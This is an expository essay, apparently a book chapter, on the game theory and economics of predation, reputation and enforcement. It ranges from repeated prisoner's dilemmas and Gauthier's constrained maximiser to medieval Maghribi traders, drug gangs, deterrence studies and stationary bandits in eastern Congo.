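Game theory offers a way to calculate how much foresight honesty requires. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two farmers, each gets 3 a year when both are peaceful and 1 when both raid, while a farmer who raids a peaceful neighbour gets 5. Suppose they expect to live side by side indefinitely, and each stays peaceful until the other raids, after which both raid every year.

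A farmer who raids then gains 2 extra this year and loses 2 in every later year. If *d* is his discount factor, the later losses are worth 2*d* / (1 − *d*) today. He does at least as well by keeping the peace when this is at least 2, or when *d* is at least 0.5, so even a moderately patient farmer leaves his neighbour alone. At a factor of 0.9, the later losses are worth 18 today.

This calculation assumes that the relationship will last. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the farmers will still be neighbours next year, each has to multiply his discount factor by 0.5. A factor of 0.95 then falls to 0.475, and even a very patient farmer raids. A known final year is even worse for cooperation. Both farmers will raid in that year because they have no future cooperation to lose. Neither then has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year,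 back to the first.

The folk theorem generalizes this result. If players are patient enough and their dealings have no known end, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player averages more than he could guarantee himself whatever the others do. Each farmer can guarantee himself 1 by always raiding.

"Almost any pattern" includes regular plunder as well as peace, so foresight may not prevent predation. Suppose A raids B every second year and B puts up with it because both know that resistance would start a permanent war. A averages 4 a year and B averages 1.5, which is more than the 1 he would get from war. If both have discount factors of at least about 0.85, neither can do better by changing only his own behaviour, and B submits because he is far-sighted.

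Permanent raiding also remains an equilibrium however patient the farmers are, since neither gains by stopping alone. Skaperdas thinks it is the most robust one. It requires only very simple strategies and is more obvious than most of the alternatives. It also survives renegotiation, whereas the threat that protects peace may not. After a raid, both farmers would lose 2 a year by carrying out the threat of endless war, so they have a reason to forgive and start again. If A expects forgiveness, he has less reason to refrain from raiding.

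So far, the victim has always known who raided him. In a larger group, he may not. Let *u* be the probability that nobody traces a raid to the person who did it, and suppose that the group keeps peace with him unless someone does. His expected future loss shrinks to (1 − *u*) of what it was, and peace pays only when *d* is at least

1 / (2 − *u*).

| Chance that a raid goes untraced | Lowest discount factor at which peace pays |
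|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1 |

The threshold reaches 1 when nobody can trace a raid, as with the ring of Gyges, so no agent that discounts the future at all stays peaceful.

The formula also describes the sensible knave. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 stays peaceful when the chance of being traced is above about 5 per cent, and raids when it is lower. He does not need to commit himself to a life of crime or of honesty, because he can judge each opportunity separately. (If he expects many safe opportunities later, he will be somewhat more careful, since he needs a good name to use them.)

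A group that cannot find the culprit could punish everyone instead. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that this can keep patient strangers honest. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating the people he meets, they do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the person who started it. But a single mistake can then destroy cooperation for the whole group.

Skaperdas argues that if long time horizons were enough to restrain people, they would not need laws, courts or constitutions. The existence of courts is weak evidence that long horizons are not enough, since people might keep courts only because they settle disputes with less loss than feuds do. Foresight restrains people well when they will meet again and know who did what. Many opportunities for theft and fraud lack one or both of these conditions, which is a better reason to doubt that foresight is enough.

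### When patience favours fighting

Repeated dealings keep the peace only if the victim is still there to retaliate. Skaperdas examines what happens when the winner of a fight can eliminate the loser, which is close to the Foole's example of the kingdom. Robinson and Xena now have a surplus of 100 to divide in each of two periods, today and tomorrow. They have already armed equally, so each would get half in a settlement or have an even chance of winning a fight. A fight destroys 20 of today's surplus and leaves 80 for the winner.

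If they settle today, they will have to arm again tomorrow at a cost of 20 each. If they fight, the winner has the island to himself or herself tomorrow and needs no arms. These are the average results for each of them:

| | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | 50 | 30 |
| Fight | 40 | 50 |

Settling is worth 50 + 30*d* and fighting is worth 40 + 50*d*, so they fight if *d* is above 0.5. In the farmers' game, peace was the better choice above that same threshold, though the two match only because of the numbers in these examples. Fighting lowers each one's payoff by 10 today and saves 20 in arms tomorrow, and a patient person gives the saving more weight. With more periods, the winner saves on arms for longer, and if the same choice continued indefinitely, they would fight whenever *d* is above one third.

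In Skaperdas's model, less destructive fighting also makes war more likely. If both sides choose their arms in the usual way and a fraction *a* of the surplus survives a fight, the threshold is 2(1 − *a*) / *a*. It is 0.5 when 80 per cent survives and about 0.22 when 90 per cent does. (Skaperdas states the opposite relationship in a footnote, but his formula gives the one described here.) If a fight destroys more than a third of the surplus, the threshold is above 1 and the two sides always settle.

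The problem would disappear if Robinson and Xena could make a binding promise to disarm. Settling would then be worth 50 in both periods and would always be better than fighting. Skaperdas identifies the lack of such commitments as the key to his result.

He suggests that some ethnic conflicts have this structure, because the people fighting care intensely about land for future generations. The example shows how concern for the future can lead to war, but it does not fit a maximiser, who would not die for his descendants. A dispute between two drug gangs over a street corner would fit better, if the winner can expect to keep the corner without much further trouble.

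### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" is an agent that has trained itself to keep its agreements with others who do the same. It cooperates with them as long as this leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated, and it does not cheat them even when nobody would find out. It treats everyone else as an ordinary maximiser would.

The disposition benefits people only if others can tell who has it. Ordinary maximisers would find no one to cooperate with them if everyone could judge everyone else's disposition perfectly, but if nobody could judge it at all, they could benefit from others' trust and then break it. Gauthier thought real people are in between, or "translucent", so he worked out how good their judgement has to be for the disposition to benefit them.

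He gave a payoff of 1 for cheating someone who cooperates, 2/3 when both cooperate, 1/3 when neither does and 0 for being cheated. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes an ordinary one for its own kind while the ordinary one reads it correctly and cheats it. If *r* is the constrained share of the population, a constrained maximiser can expect

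1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3,

and an ordinary one can expect

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

A constrained maximiser does better than an ordinary one when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*, where *p* is the chance of recognising a fellow cooperator, *q* is the chance of being exploited, and *r* is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than three times *q*. If only a tenth is constrained, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*, so the first few constrained maximisers need to be excellent judges of character. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, *p* must be more than twice *q*.

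In *The Rational Bully*, Friedman gives a reason to think honest people can profit when others can tell they are honest, though he doesn't mention Gauthier. Suppose an employee would steal $2,000 of stock a year, which is worth only $1,700 to him after the trouble of hiding it. His employer loses the $2,000 and spends another $500 on watching him. If she could recognise an honest worker, she would gain by paying him anything up to $2,500 more, and a raise above $1,700 would be worth more to him than stealing. Friedman thinks she can often recognise one, because faces and voices reveal a good deal, and a liar has to think as himself and as the person he is pretending to be at the same time.

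He does not expect everyone to become honest. If nearly all workers were honest, employers would stop checking, and a moderately good liar could earn the higher wage and still steal stock. The number of cheats settles at the level where other people have reason to watch for them just enough to keep that number steady. The best con men keep cheating, while most other people do better by being honest.

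Friedman also points out that people can benefit from being recognizably violent. A man who is known to beat up anyone who offends him gets his way without many fights, as long as few others do the same. Friedman expects bullies to do worse where people can choose whom to work for, marry or trade with, since people can then avoid them. The same freedom should reward honesty, so he predicts that people are nicer in market societies than in societies where others assign these relationships. He gives no data for this, and the effect would be hard to separate from other differences between such societies.

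### Objections to constrained maximisation

People probably cannot read each other well enough. If each person judges the other's disposition correctly 75 per cent of the time, and the two judgements are independent, *p* is about 56 per cent and *q* is about 19 per cent. The ratio of *p* to *q* is then exactly three, so in a population where half the people are constrained, they have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of more than 200 studies of lie detection in 2006 and found that people told lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. At that rate, the ratio is only about 1.2. Judging someone's character over years of acquaintance is probably easier than catching a stranger in one lie. But the prospect of future dealings already discourages cheating among people who have known each other for years,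 so Gauthier's theory is needed most among strangers, whose dispositions are probably the hardest to judge.

A second problem is that even if it was rational to become a constrained maximiser, a person still gains more by cheating once the other side has done its part. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and because threats no longer work on him, the robber has no reason to carry them out. It was rational to take the drug, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. Gauthier disagreed and held that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it.

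That dispute does not affect what a constrained maximiser does, but it matters whether an ordinary maximiser could and would become one. The ordinary maximiser would need some way to change its own motives, and it would prefer to leave itself an exception for very large, safe gains. Someone who returns every lost wallet but would embezzle ten million dollars if he were sure to get away with it may look completely honest to his friends. They could rule him out only by knowing what he would do in a situation that may never arise. Unclear signs of character are least likely to reveal this kind of exception, so the problem of the sensible knave remains, although he now cheats only when the gain is very large and safe.

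Constrained maximisers also have no reason to spare people who cannot offer them anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theories may leave severely disabled people, the global poor and animals outside the protection of justice, because an agreement for mutual benefit includes only those who can contribute to it or threaten to disrupt it. Gauthier did require that nobody enter the agreement with advantages gained by making others worse off, because people could not be relied on to keep an agreement with those who had just robbed them. This requirement protects potential partners but gives a powerful group little reason to stop robbing people it never needs to cooperate with.

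In a 2013 article, Gauthier gave up the idea that the parties are maximisers, even constrained ones, and described them instead as rational cooperators. Rational cooperators look for a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If there are several, they work out, for each person, what proportion of that person's greatest possible gain from cooperation each outcome provides, and choose the outcome in which the smallest proportion is as large as possible.

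In the farmers' game, cooperation raises each farmer's payoff from 1 to 3. If one farmer raided the other in two years out of three while the other stayed peaceful, he would average about 4.3, the most he could get without pushing the other below 1. Peace therefore gives each farmer a gain of 2 out of a possible gain of about 3.3, or 60 per cent. Any other division that wastes nothing gives one of them a smaller percentage of his possible gain, so rational cooperators choose peace.

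According to the Stanford entry, Gauthier was proposing a different account of what it is rational for these agents to do, without giving them any motive besides self-interest. As with Kant's argument, a maximiser who is wrong about what is rational can still raid, so a community of rational cooperators would still have to find such agents and make raiding a net loss for them.

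## How private and public enforcement make predation unprofitable

A community can make raiding a net loss by changing any term in the taking rule. The man who steals a bicycle from outside the station saves $300 at a total cost of $170. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others held constant, for buying a bicycle to become his better option.

| Term | Now | Theft stops paying | What might do it |
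|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $300 | below $170 | A registered frame number that makes the bicycle hard to use or sell |
| Effort | $20 | above $150 | A much stronger lock |
| Chance of being caught | 10% | above 23% | A guard at the station |
| Penalty | $1,000 | above $2,300 | A heavier fine |
| Lost future dealings | $50 | above $180 | Neighbours who stop hiring him |

Owners can change the first two terms by themselves. Since 1998 the European Union has required new cars to have an immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard found that this requirement substantially reduced car theft in the Netherlands, even after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. But defence can take a lot of time, and Robinson and Xena spend half of theirs on it. The other three terms depend on other people to find the culprit, punish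 him or refuse to deal with him, and people sometimes do all three without a state.

### Merchants who shun a cheat

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants from the Muslim west, now known as the Maghribi traders, shipped goods all over the Mediterranean. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, give the example of a trader in Fustat (Old Cairo) who had an agent in Palermo sell his goods. This saved the trader a great deal, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

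In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif proposed that the Maghribi traders controlled their agents through a coalition. Its members hired one another, passed on news of anyone who cheated, and refused to employ him afterwards. An agent who cheated one merchant therefore stood to lose work from every member.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains that joining the boycott can be in a merchant's own interest even if he has lost nothing to the cheat. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent can steal 100 dinars from a cargo. His future work for this merchant is worth 60 dinars to him, and an honest agent can also expect work worth 90 from other merchants. An honest agent would lose 150 by stealing, so he hands over the money. A known cheat expects no other work, so he would lose only 60 and he steals. A merchant who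 understands this will prefer the honest agent, even if he thinks the two men have the same character and even if nobody would punish him for hiring the cheat.

The boycott works only because people expect it. If everyone thought that only the victim would react, a known cheat would have as much outside work to lose as anyone else, and other merchants would have no reason to avoid him. The boycott also works only if agents are fairly easy to replace. In the example, a merchant could keep the cheat honest by making the job worth another 40 dinars to him, and would do so if finding someone else cost more than that.

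Most of the evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left discarded papers that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents connected with the traders, mainly letters between merchants and agents. One concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained to a former business associate that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and that nobody had been repudiated as much as he had.

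Another trader, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā of al-Mahdiyya in Tunisia, wrote that people who owed him money conspired to withhold it after a merchant in Fustat accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale. This pressure was possible because most traders worked both for themselves and for others. Greif found that 71 per cent of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the documents were both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa in the mid-twelfth century. The goods that a merchant's colleagues held for him and the money they owed him served as a deposit that he would forfeit by cheating.

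### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

Edwards and Ogilvie object that the traders also had courts and used them. Jewish courts heard most civil cases, and their officials could hand over a Jew who did not pay his debts to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many traders who cooperated informally also had formal partnerships, which set out each person's investment and share of the profits. In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements. They deny that this network was exclusive or had a clear membership, and argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed.

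Greif and his critics disagree partly about the meaning of single words. Abūn's letter mentions what someone heard in the "court" of the head of the Jewish academy in Jerusalem, which would make his case a legal one. Greif replies that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. He also says that all the secondary works his critics cite mention only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in a Muslim court. In Yaḥyā's case, the accuser went to court several times without result, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done.

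This last case supports Greif's view of what agents feared, but it also shows how courts could help, because a hearing made an accusation public. Greif agrees that courts publicised misconduct and helped to define it. The historian Jessica Goldberg took a middle position in *Making Reputation Work* (2011), arguing that the business community used reputation to enforce agreements, but in a rather different way from the one Greif proposed.

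The letters show more clearly that traders feared for their reputations than that this fear kept them honest. Fraud that went unsuspected would not appear in them, so nobody can say how many agents committed it. The surviving cases do show that losing trade could be a serious penalty, whether or not the people who imposed it formed a coalition in Greif's sense.

### Drug gangs in Merseyside

Drug dealers cannot go to court when a rival takes over their street corner, so they must settle who sells where by other means. Campana, Giovannetti and colleagues (2025), in *Criminal Property Rights Suppress Violence in Urban Drug Markets*, studied how 134 organised crime groups did this in Merseyside, the English county that includes Liverpool. The researchers counted a gang as having a property right over an area if no other gang tried to use it.

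Their basic model has three gangs and three areas, which bring in revenues *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from best to worst. Each gang goes out to work from a base elsewhere. The more active gangs are, the larger the share of their time they spend at work. If a gang arrives in an area where a rival is already working, it pays a cost *c* for the clash and leaves with nothing. It cannot see an area before it gets there, so it has to rely on *q*, the probability it gives to finding the area free. Its best plan is to try the areas in order of their score,

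*u* − *c*/*q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the revenues are 10, 8 and 5 and a clash costs 2. Each gang starts with its own area, which it knows to be free, so *q* is 1 there. The worst area scores 3 for its holder, and the middle one scores 6 for its holder. The table gives the scores of the two better areas for an intruding gang.

| Time each gang spends at work | Best area, to an intruder | Middle area, to an intruder | Result |
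|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 0 | Each gang keeps to its own area |
| 67% | 4 | 2 | Two gangs clash over the best area, and the third keeps the middle one |
| 33% | 7 | 5 | Gangs clash in both the best and the middle areas |

When gangs are at work most of the time, an intruder would probably run into the holder, so intruders stay away. As gangs become less active, intrusion becomes worth the risk, first in the best area and then also in the middle one. If *η* is the time a gang spends at work divided by the time it spends at its base, all three areas are secure when *η* is above (*u*₁ − *u*₃)/*c*. The middle area remains secure until *η* falls below (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/*c* or (*u*₂ − *u*₃)/*c*, whichever is larger. In the example, the limit is 2.5 for all three areas to be secure and 1.5 for the middle area.

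The researchers compared the model with police records from January 2015 to April 2018. The records cover 106,610 incidents in 180 areas of about 8,000 residents each, including 626 cases of serious violence involving at least one gang member. The researchers used the number of recorded drug-dealing offences as a proxy for an area's revenue. They measured control by the length of a "streak", the number of days that passed while the same gang committed every gang-related crime in an area.

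Areas with 55 to 155 drug-dealing cases had little violence and long streaks. In areas with more than 155 cases, more gangs were active, violence rose with revenue, and streaks were shorter. This resembles the middle row of the table, where gangs respect one another's claims except in the most profitable place. A simulation with ten gangs and ten areas produced a similar pattern.

Campana and colleagues call these findings descriptive and did not estimate how much a property right reduces violence. They fitted curves to the data and placed Merseyside in the middle range of activity because its pattern resembled the model's prediction for that range. The records contain nothing about victims, so some of the 626 cases may have had nothing to do with territory. Streaks are an imperfect measure of control because they can end only when the police link a crime to another gang, which may happen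 more often where the police record more crime.

If the model is right, police pressure that keeps gangs off the streets without breaking them up could increase violence, because each gang would have less reason to expect a rival in the best areas. The study did not test this prediction. Peace between gangs also has limited benefit for everyone else, since it protects robbers from each other, as the articles of the *Royal Rover* did.

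### Where private order breaks down

A boycott works only if accurate news of cheating spreads quickly. If the honest agent in the earlier example cheated a merchant, he would lose 60 dinars of work from that merchant and 90 from the others. If only 40 per cent of the others found out, his loss would fall from 150 to 96, so he would take the 100 dinars. News is less likely to reach everyone in a larger group, which is why many legal scholars thought that private enforcement suits only small, close communities.

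The Maghribi traders may be a counterexample. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, used more than 200 of their letters to show how reputation could have worked across a large, scattered group. Traders in each port knew a lot about one another, and a few strong ties connected the ports. A merchant in Fustat did not have to follow the conduct of every agent in Sicily, because he could ask someone who did. So group size may matter less than whether someone trustworthy can vouch for a distant stranger.

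Boycotts are least useful against people who never expected to belong to the group, because they have no future work in it to lose. Members therefore avoid hiring them. Greif found that only about 2 per cent of the agents in his sample were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims often worked together in other ways. The traders also thought that trade with Christian Europe was very profitable but seldom used agents there. They kept one another honest partly by giving up profitable business with everyone else. Their system would hardly help against a burglar, since he does not need his victims to employ him and they usually do not know his name.

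Unequal strength is a harder problem, because a strong predator may not care whether anyone trades with him. Benson (1999), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance*, argues that people who are about equally good at fighting can agree to respect each other's property, but that a much stronger person will reject any agreement that gives him less than he could take by force. In the extreme case he enslaves the others. More often he demands tribute, limited by how much the others would lose in overthrowing him. If a village would lose 30 per cent of its harvest driving off a warlord, he can take 25 per cent every year and the villagers will do better to submit.

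Benson reads the anthropological evidence as showing that cooperation prevailed within early groups and that conflict between groups was common. He does not conclude that people need a state to live in peace. States and mafias both claim to protect people from conflict between groups, but any protector strong enough to do that can also rob them.

### Certainty and severity

Gary Becker's 1968 paper, *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offender as someone who compares the expected results of crime with those of honest work. A 20 per cent risk of losing $1,000 and a 10 per cent risk of losing $2,000 both carry an expected penalty of $200, so they should deter equally well.

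Doubling the chance of capture requires more police and courts, while doubling a fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders cared only about the expected penalty, a state could save money by catching fewer of them and imposing larger fines. This is limited in practice because few thieves could pay a fine of $200,000, and prison is expensive.

Becker also saw that people may respond differently to equal expected penalties. Someone who dislikes risk would find a small chance of a ruinous penalty worse than a larger chance of a mild one, so severity deters that person more than certainty does. But judges and others with experience of crime generally believed that certainty deters more, and Becker inferred that if they were right, offenders must like risk.

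Another explanation is impatience. A longer sentence adds years at the end, and an impatient offender gives those years little weight. The table shows the present value of a sentence, in years, if it starts at once and the offender discounts each later year.

| Sentence | Cost at a factor of 0.5 | Cost at a factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 8.0 |

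Increasing the sentence from five years to ten makes the expected penalty 77 per cent worse for the patient offender but only 3 per cent worse for the impatient one. Doubling the chance of capture would double the expected penalty for both. Longer sentences therefore mainly deter calculating offenders. Someone who acts without thinking about the future will ignore both the chance of capture and the sentence, but the sight of a policeman may still deter him.

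The evidence mostly fits this. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary studied arrest records from Florida, where penalties become much harsher when a person turns eighteen. If young people responded strongly to severity, offending should have dropped sharply at that point. Lee and McCrary estimated a fall of about 2 per cent and ruled out a fall of 11 per cent or more. They concluded that a 1 per cent longer sentence reduces young people's offending by at most 0.13 per cent.

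Detection had a much larger effect in Denmark, which greatly expanded its police DNA database in 2005. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø found in 2021 that adding people charged with crimes to the database reduced reoffending within a year by as much as 42 per cent. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in the chance of detection reduces crime by more than 2 per cent. The two studies cover different countries and kinds of offender, so the ratio between their results means little, but the gap is very wide.

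The severity of punishment also has some effect. In 2006 Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners early. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of his old sentence as well as the new one, so men convicted of similar crimes faced different extra penalties depending on how much time they had left. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found that each additional month of remaining sentence reduced the chance of reoffending by about 1.3 per cent. These men knew exactly what extra penalty they faced, whereas a teenager in Florida may have had only a vague idea of how the law changed at 18.

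### What happens when police arrive or disappear

It is hard to measure how much police reduce crime because cities send more police to places with more crime, which can make it look as if police cause theft. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky avoided this problem in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004). On 18 July 1994, a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later, the government put police guards outside every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country. It chose these places because of terrorism, so the choice did not depend on how much car theft there was nearby.

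The two economists collected records of car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994. Thirty-seven of the blocks had protected institutions. After the guards arrived, car theft on those blocks fell by about 75 per cent compared with blocks further away. Since the guards stayed at their posts, they probably reduced theft through deterrence rather than arrests.

They found no clear effect even one block away. The reduction was also small in absolute terms, at about 0.08 thefts per block per month, or three a month across all 37 blocks. A thief who will take any car can easily go to another block, and John Donohue, Daniel Ho and Patrick Leahy later reanalysed the data and argued that some of the thefts had moved to other blocks.

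If the police leave a whole city, thieves don't need to move to avoid them. Montreal's police went on strike on 7 October 1969. By the end of the day, robbers had held up six banks, crowds had looted about a hundred shops, and two people were dead. The strike is poor evidence about ordinary crime, because taxi drivers used it to attack a limousine company they had been fighting for months, and much of the looting grew out of that riot.

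The criminologist Johannes Andenaes described what happened in Denmark after the German occupiers arrested the country's police force in September 1944. An improvised watch corps took over, but it was of little use unless it caught someone in the act. Robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to around a hundred, even though courts gave much heavier sentences to the few robbers who came before them. Embezzlement and fraud did not increase noticeably. Andenaes pointed out that once such a crime is discovered, it is usually clear who did it, so the loss of the police changed the risk of being caught much less. Wartime shortages probably account for some of the robberies, but they would not explain why fraud stayed level.

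Recent estimates for ordinary changes in policing are smaller. Aaron Chalfin and colleagues (2022) studied 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018 and estimated that a city prevents one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers it adds. In Bogotá, Christopher Blattman and colleagues randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. Much of the property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 or 3 per cent. Homicides and rapes may have fallen by 5 per cent across the city, although this result was less certain.

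Blattman and colleagues suggest that police on the street may deter crimes of passion more easily than crimes of calculation. A calculating offender pays more attention to risk, but he can respond to a patrol by choosing another street, which leaves total crime unchanged. Two men about to fight outside a bar will not move to a street without police. A higher risk of capture everywhere, such as the one the Danish database created, should deter the calculating thief more than a visible guard in one place.

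### When a penalty weakens conscience

Enforcement designed for people who maximise their own gain may do harm when most people don't. Machiavelli advised lawmakers to assume that "all men are wicked", and Hume gave similar advice in his maxim about knaves. The economist Samuel Bowles argues in *Machiavelli's Mistake* that this is less prudent than it looks, because rules that treat people as selfish can weaken their moral motives and so make the assumption more accurate.

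His main example is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at day care centres in Haifa. Some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. Six centres introduced a small fine for lateness, and others had no fine, for comparison. Parents at the six centres were then late about twice as often as before. These centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the parents went on arriving late.

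Bowles suggests that the fine put a price on lateness, so parents stopped seeing it as an imposition on the teachers and began to see it as something they could buy. Suppose being late is worth 8 to a mother, but her guilt about the teacher weighs 10 against it, so she comes on time. If a fine of 5 replaces the guilt, she comes late, and if the centre then drops the fine, she has neither guilt nor a fine to deter her. A fine of 9 would have been enough to make her come on time.

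Bowles agrees that a high enough fine would have changed the parents' behaviour. He also discusses Boston's firefighters, who claimed 13,431 sick days in a year, up from 6,432, after the fire commissioner limited their sick leave and then cancelled their holiday bonuses. He thinks a larger penalty would probably have ended the false claims, but he doubts that it could have made anyone brave, because nobody can measure bravery well enough to fine people for lacking it.

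The Haifa result can also be explained without appealing to conscience. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would turn their child away. They could infer from the small fine that the consequences were mild, so even a purely self-interested parent could have started coming late.

Being ten minutes late is also not much like theft. People can treat a fine for lateness as a fee, but a burglary conviction marks the burglar as a wrongdoer, both to himself and to everyone who knows him. Bowles himself thinks that the message a penalty conveys may matter more than the money, and that well-designed penalties can strengthen moral motives. Rules that treat honest people as suspects are probably the greater danger. A shop that searches every employee each evening to catch the one in twenty who steals may stop that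 one but lose the goodwill of the other nineteen, some of whom will take things that a search does not reveal.

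## How those who enforce the rules are themselves restrained

Penalties deter predation only if someone is strong enough to impose them, and anyone strong enough to stop every thief in a district can also rob everyone in it. The government agent in Duffy and Kim's laboratory experiment could not steal, but no experimenter prevents generals, police chiefs and kings from stealing. Skaperdas calls the question of who will guard the guardians the fundamental problem of governance.

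### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1990s that even a ruler who cares only about his own income may have a reason to protect his subjects. A roving bandit takes what he can and moves on, so he does not care whether his victims have anything next year. A stationary bandit holds one territory and takes from the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them enough to keep producing. He also drives off other thieves, because he cannot tax what they have already taken.

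Suppose the people of a district would produce 100 a year untaxed, and produce less as the tax rises because they keep less of what they make. At a tax rate of *t*, they produce 100(1 − *t*) and the ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

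A stationary bandit sets the tax rate at 50 per cent, where his revenue peaks at 25. His subjects keep a quarter of what they would have if nobody took anything from them, but that is more than they would have if roving bandits took everything each year and nobody bothered to produce. He would also pay for a canal that raised output by a tenth, as long as it cost him less than the 2.5 a year it added to his revenue.

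But once the ruler's subjects have produced 50, he could seize it all. If nobody produces anything for him after that, he gains an extra 25 this year and loses 25 in every later year. Taxing is at least as good for him only if his discount factor is 0.5 or more.

The risk of losing power makes later revenue count for less, just as the risk of losing a neighbour did for the two farmers, so even a patient ruler plunders if he is likely enough to be overthrown. A lower risk is enough when he can seize more than one harvest. If people own animals and tools worth 200, he can seize 250 at once, and taxing is better for him only if his discount factor multiplied by his chance of surviving the year is at least 0.9. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 then plunders if his yearly risk of overthrow exceeds about 5 per cent.

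### Armed groups in eastern Congo

There is little data on how bandits become rulers, because states began to keep statistics only after they had formed. Eastern Congo is an unusual place where this process can be observed, because the central government lost control of large areas there in the 1990s and dozens of armed groups moved in. One of them, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in 2017. It took a census in each village, collected a monthly poll tax from 38,480 adults, punished theft and had its own anthem.

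Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. His team spent a week in each village, interviewing households privately and checking their accounts against those of local history specialists. He then used two sudden changes in world prices that the armed groups did not cause. In 2000 processing firms rushed to buy coltan, a mineral used in Sony's new PlayStation 2, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe place for their money.

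Miners can hide gold more easily than coltan, because a gold miner produces a few grams a day while a coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms, which porters carry out in sacks. When coltan became valuable, attacks on coltan areas increased, and armed groups then settled at the mines, taxed the sacks on the road and provided protection. When gold became valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they taxed what they could see, such as food markets, and charged miners for permission to work. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation, territorial control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33.

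These results fit Olson's account of why bandits settle, but settling did not always help the people they taxed. Sánchez de la Sierra measured villages' welfare by households' cattle purchases and the number of weddings and people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a Congolese militia and 0.32 higher under soldiers of the national army running illegal protection rackets. It was no higher under groups with foreign ties. An estimate based on a 2003 peace agreement, which made several groups withdraw, also showed a benefit from militias and no robust benefit from the main foreign-backed group.

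Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that militias and the army gave some weight to the population's welfare, in which case internal restraint made part of the difference. But strength may have mattered as much as goodwill. The benefit from militias came mainly from large regional ones, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases. Village militias had much closer ties to the people they ruled but showed no clear benefit, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone.

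In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) used the same data to test whether a bandit's behaviour depends on how long he expects to stay, which the earlier study did not do. They studied the FDLR, a brutal group that descended from the forces behind the 1994 genocide in Rwanda and had few ties to Congolese villagers. By 2008 it taxed all 18 sampled villages in its main territory, collecting about $500 a year from each in poll taxes, and rarely attacked them.

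In 2009, 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove the FDLR into a nearby forest. It could no longer tax villages regularly, but it could still enter them at night for half an hour. The share of these villages that it pillaged in a year rose from 5 to 34 per cent, with no such rise elsewhere. A former fighter told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". Revenge is unlikely to explain the change, because attacks that villagers saw as punishment did not increase significantly.

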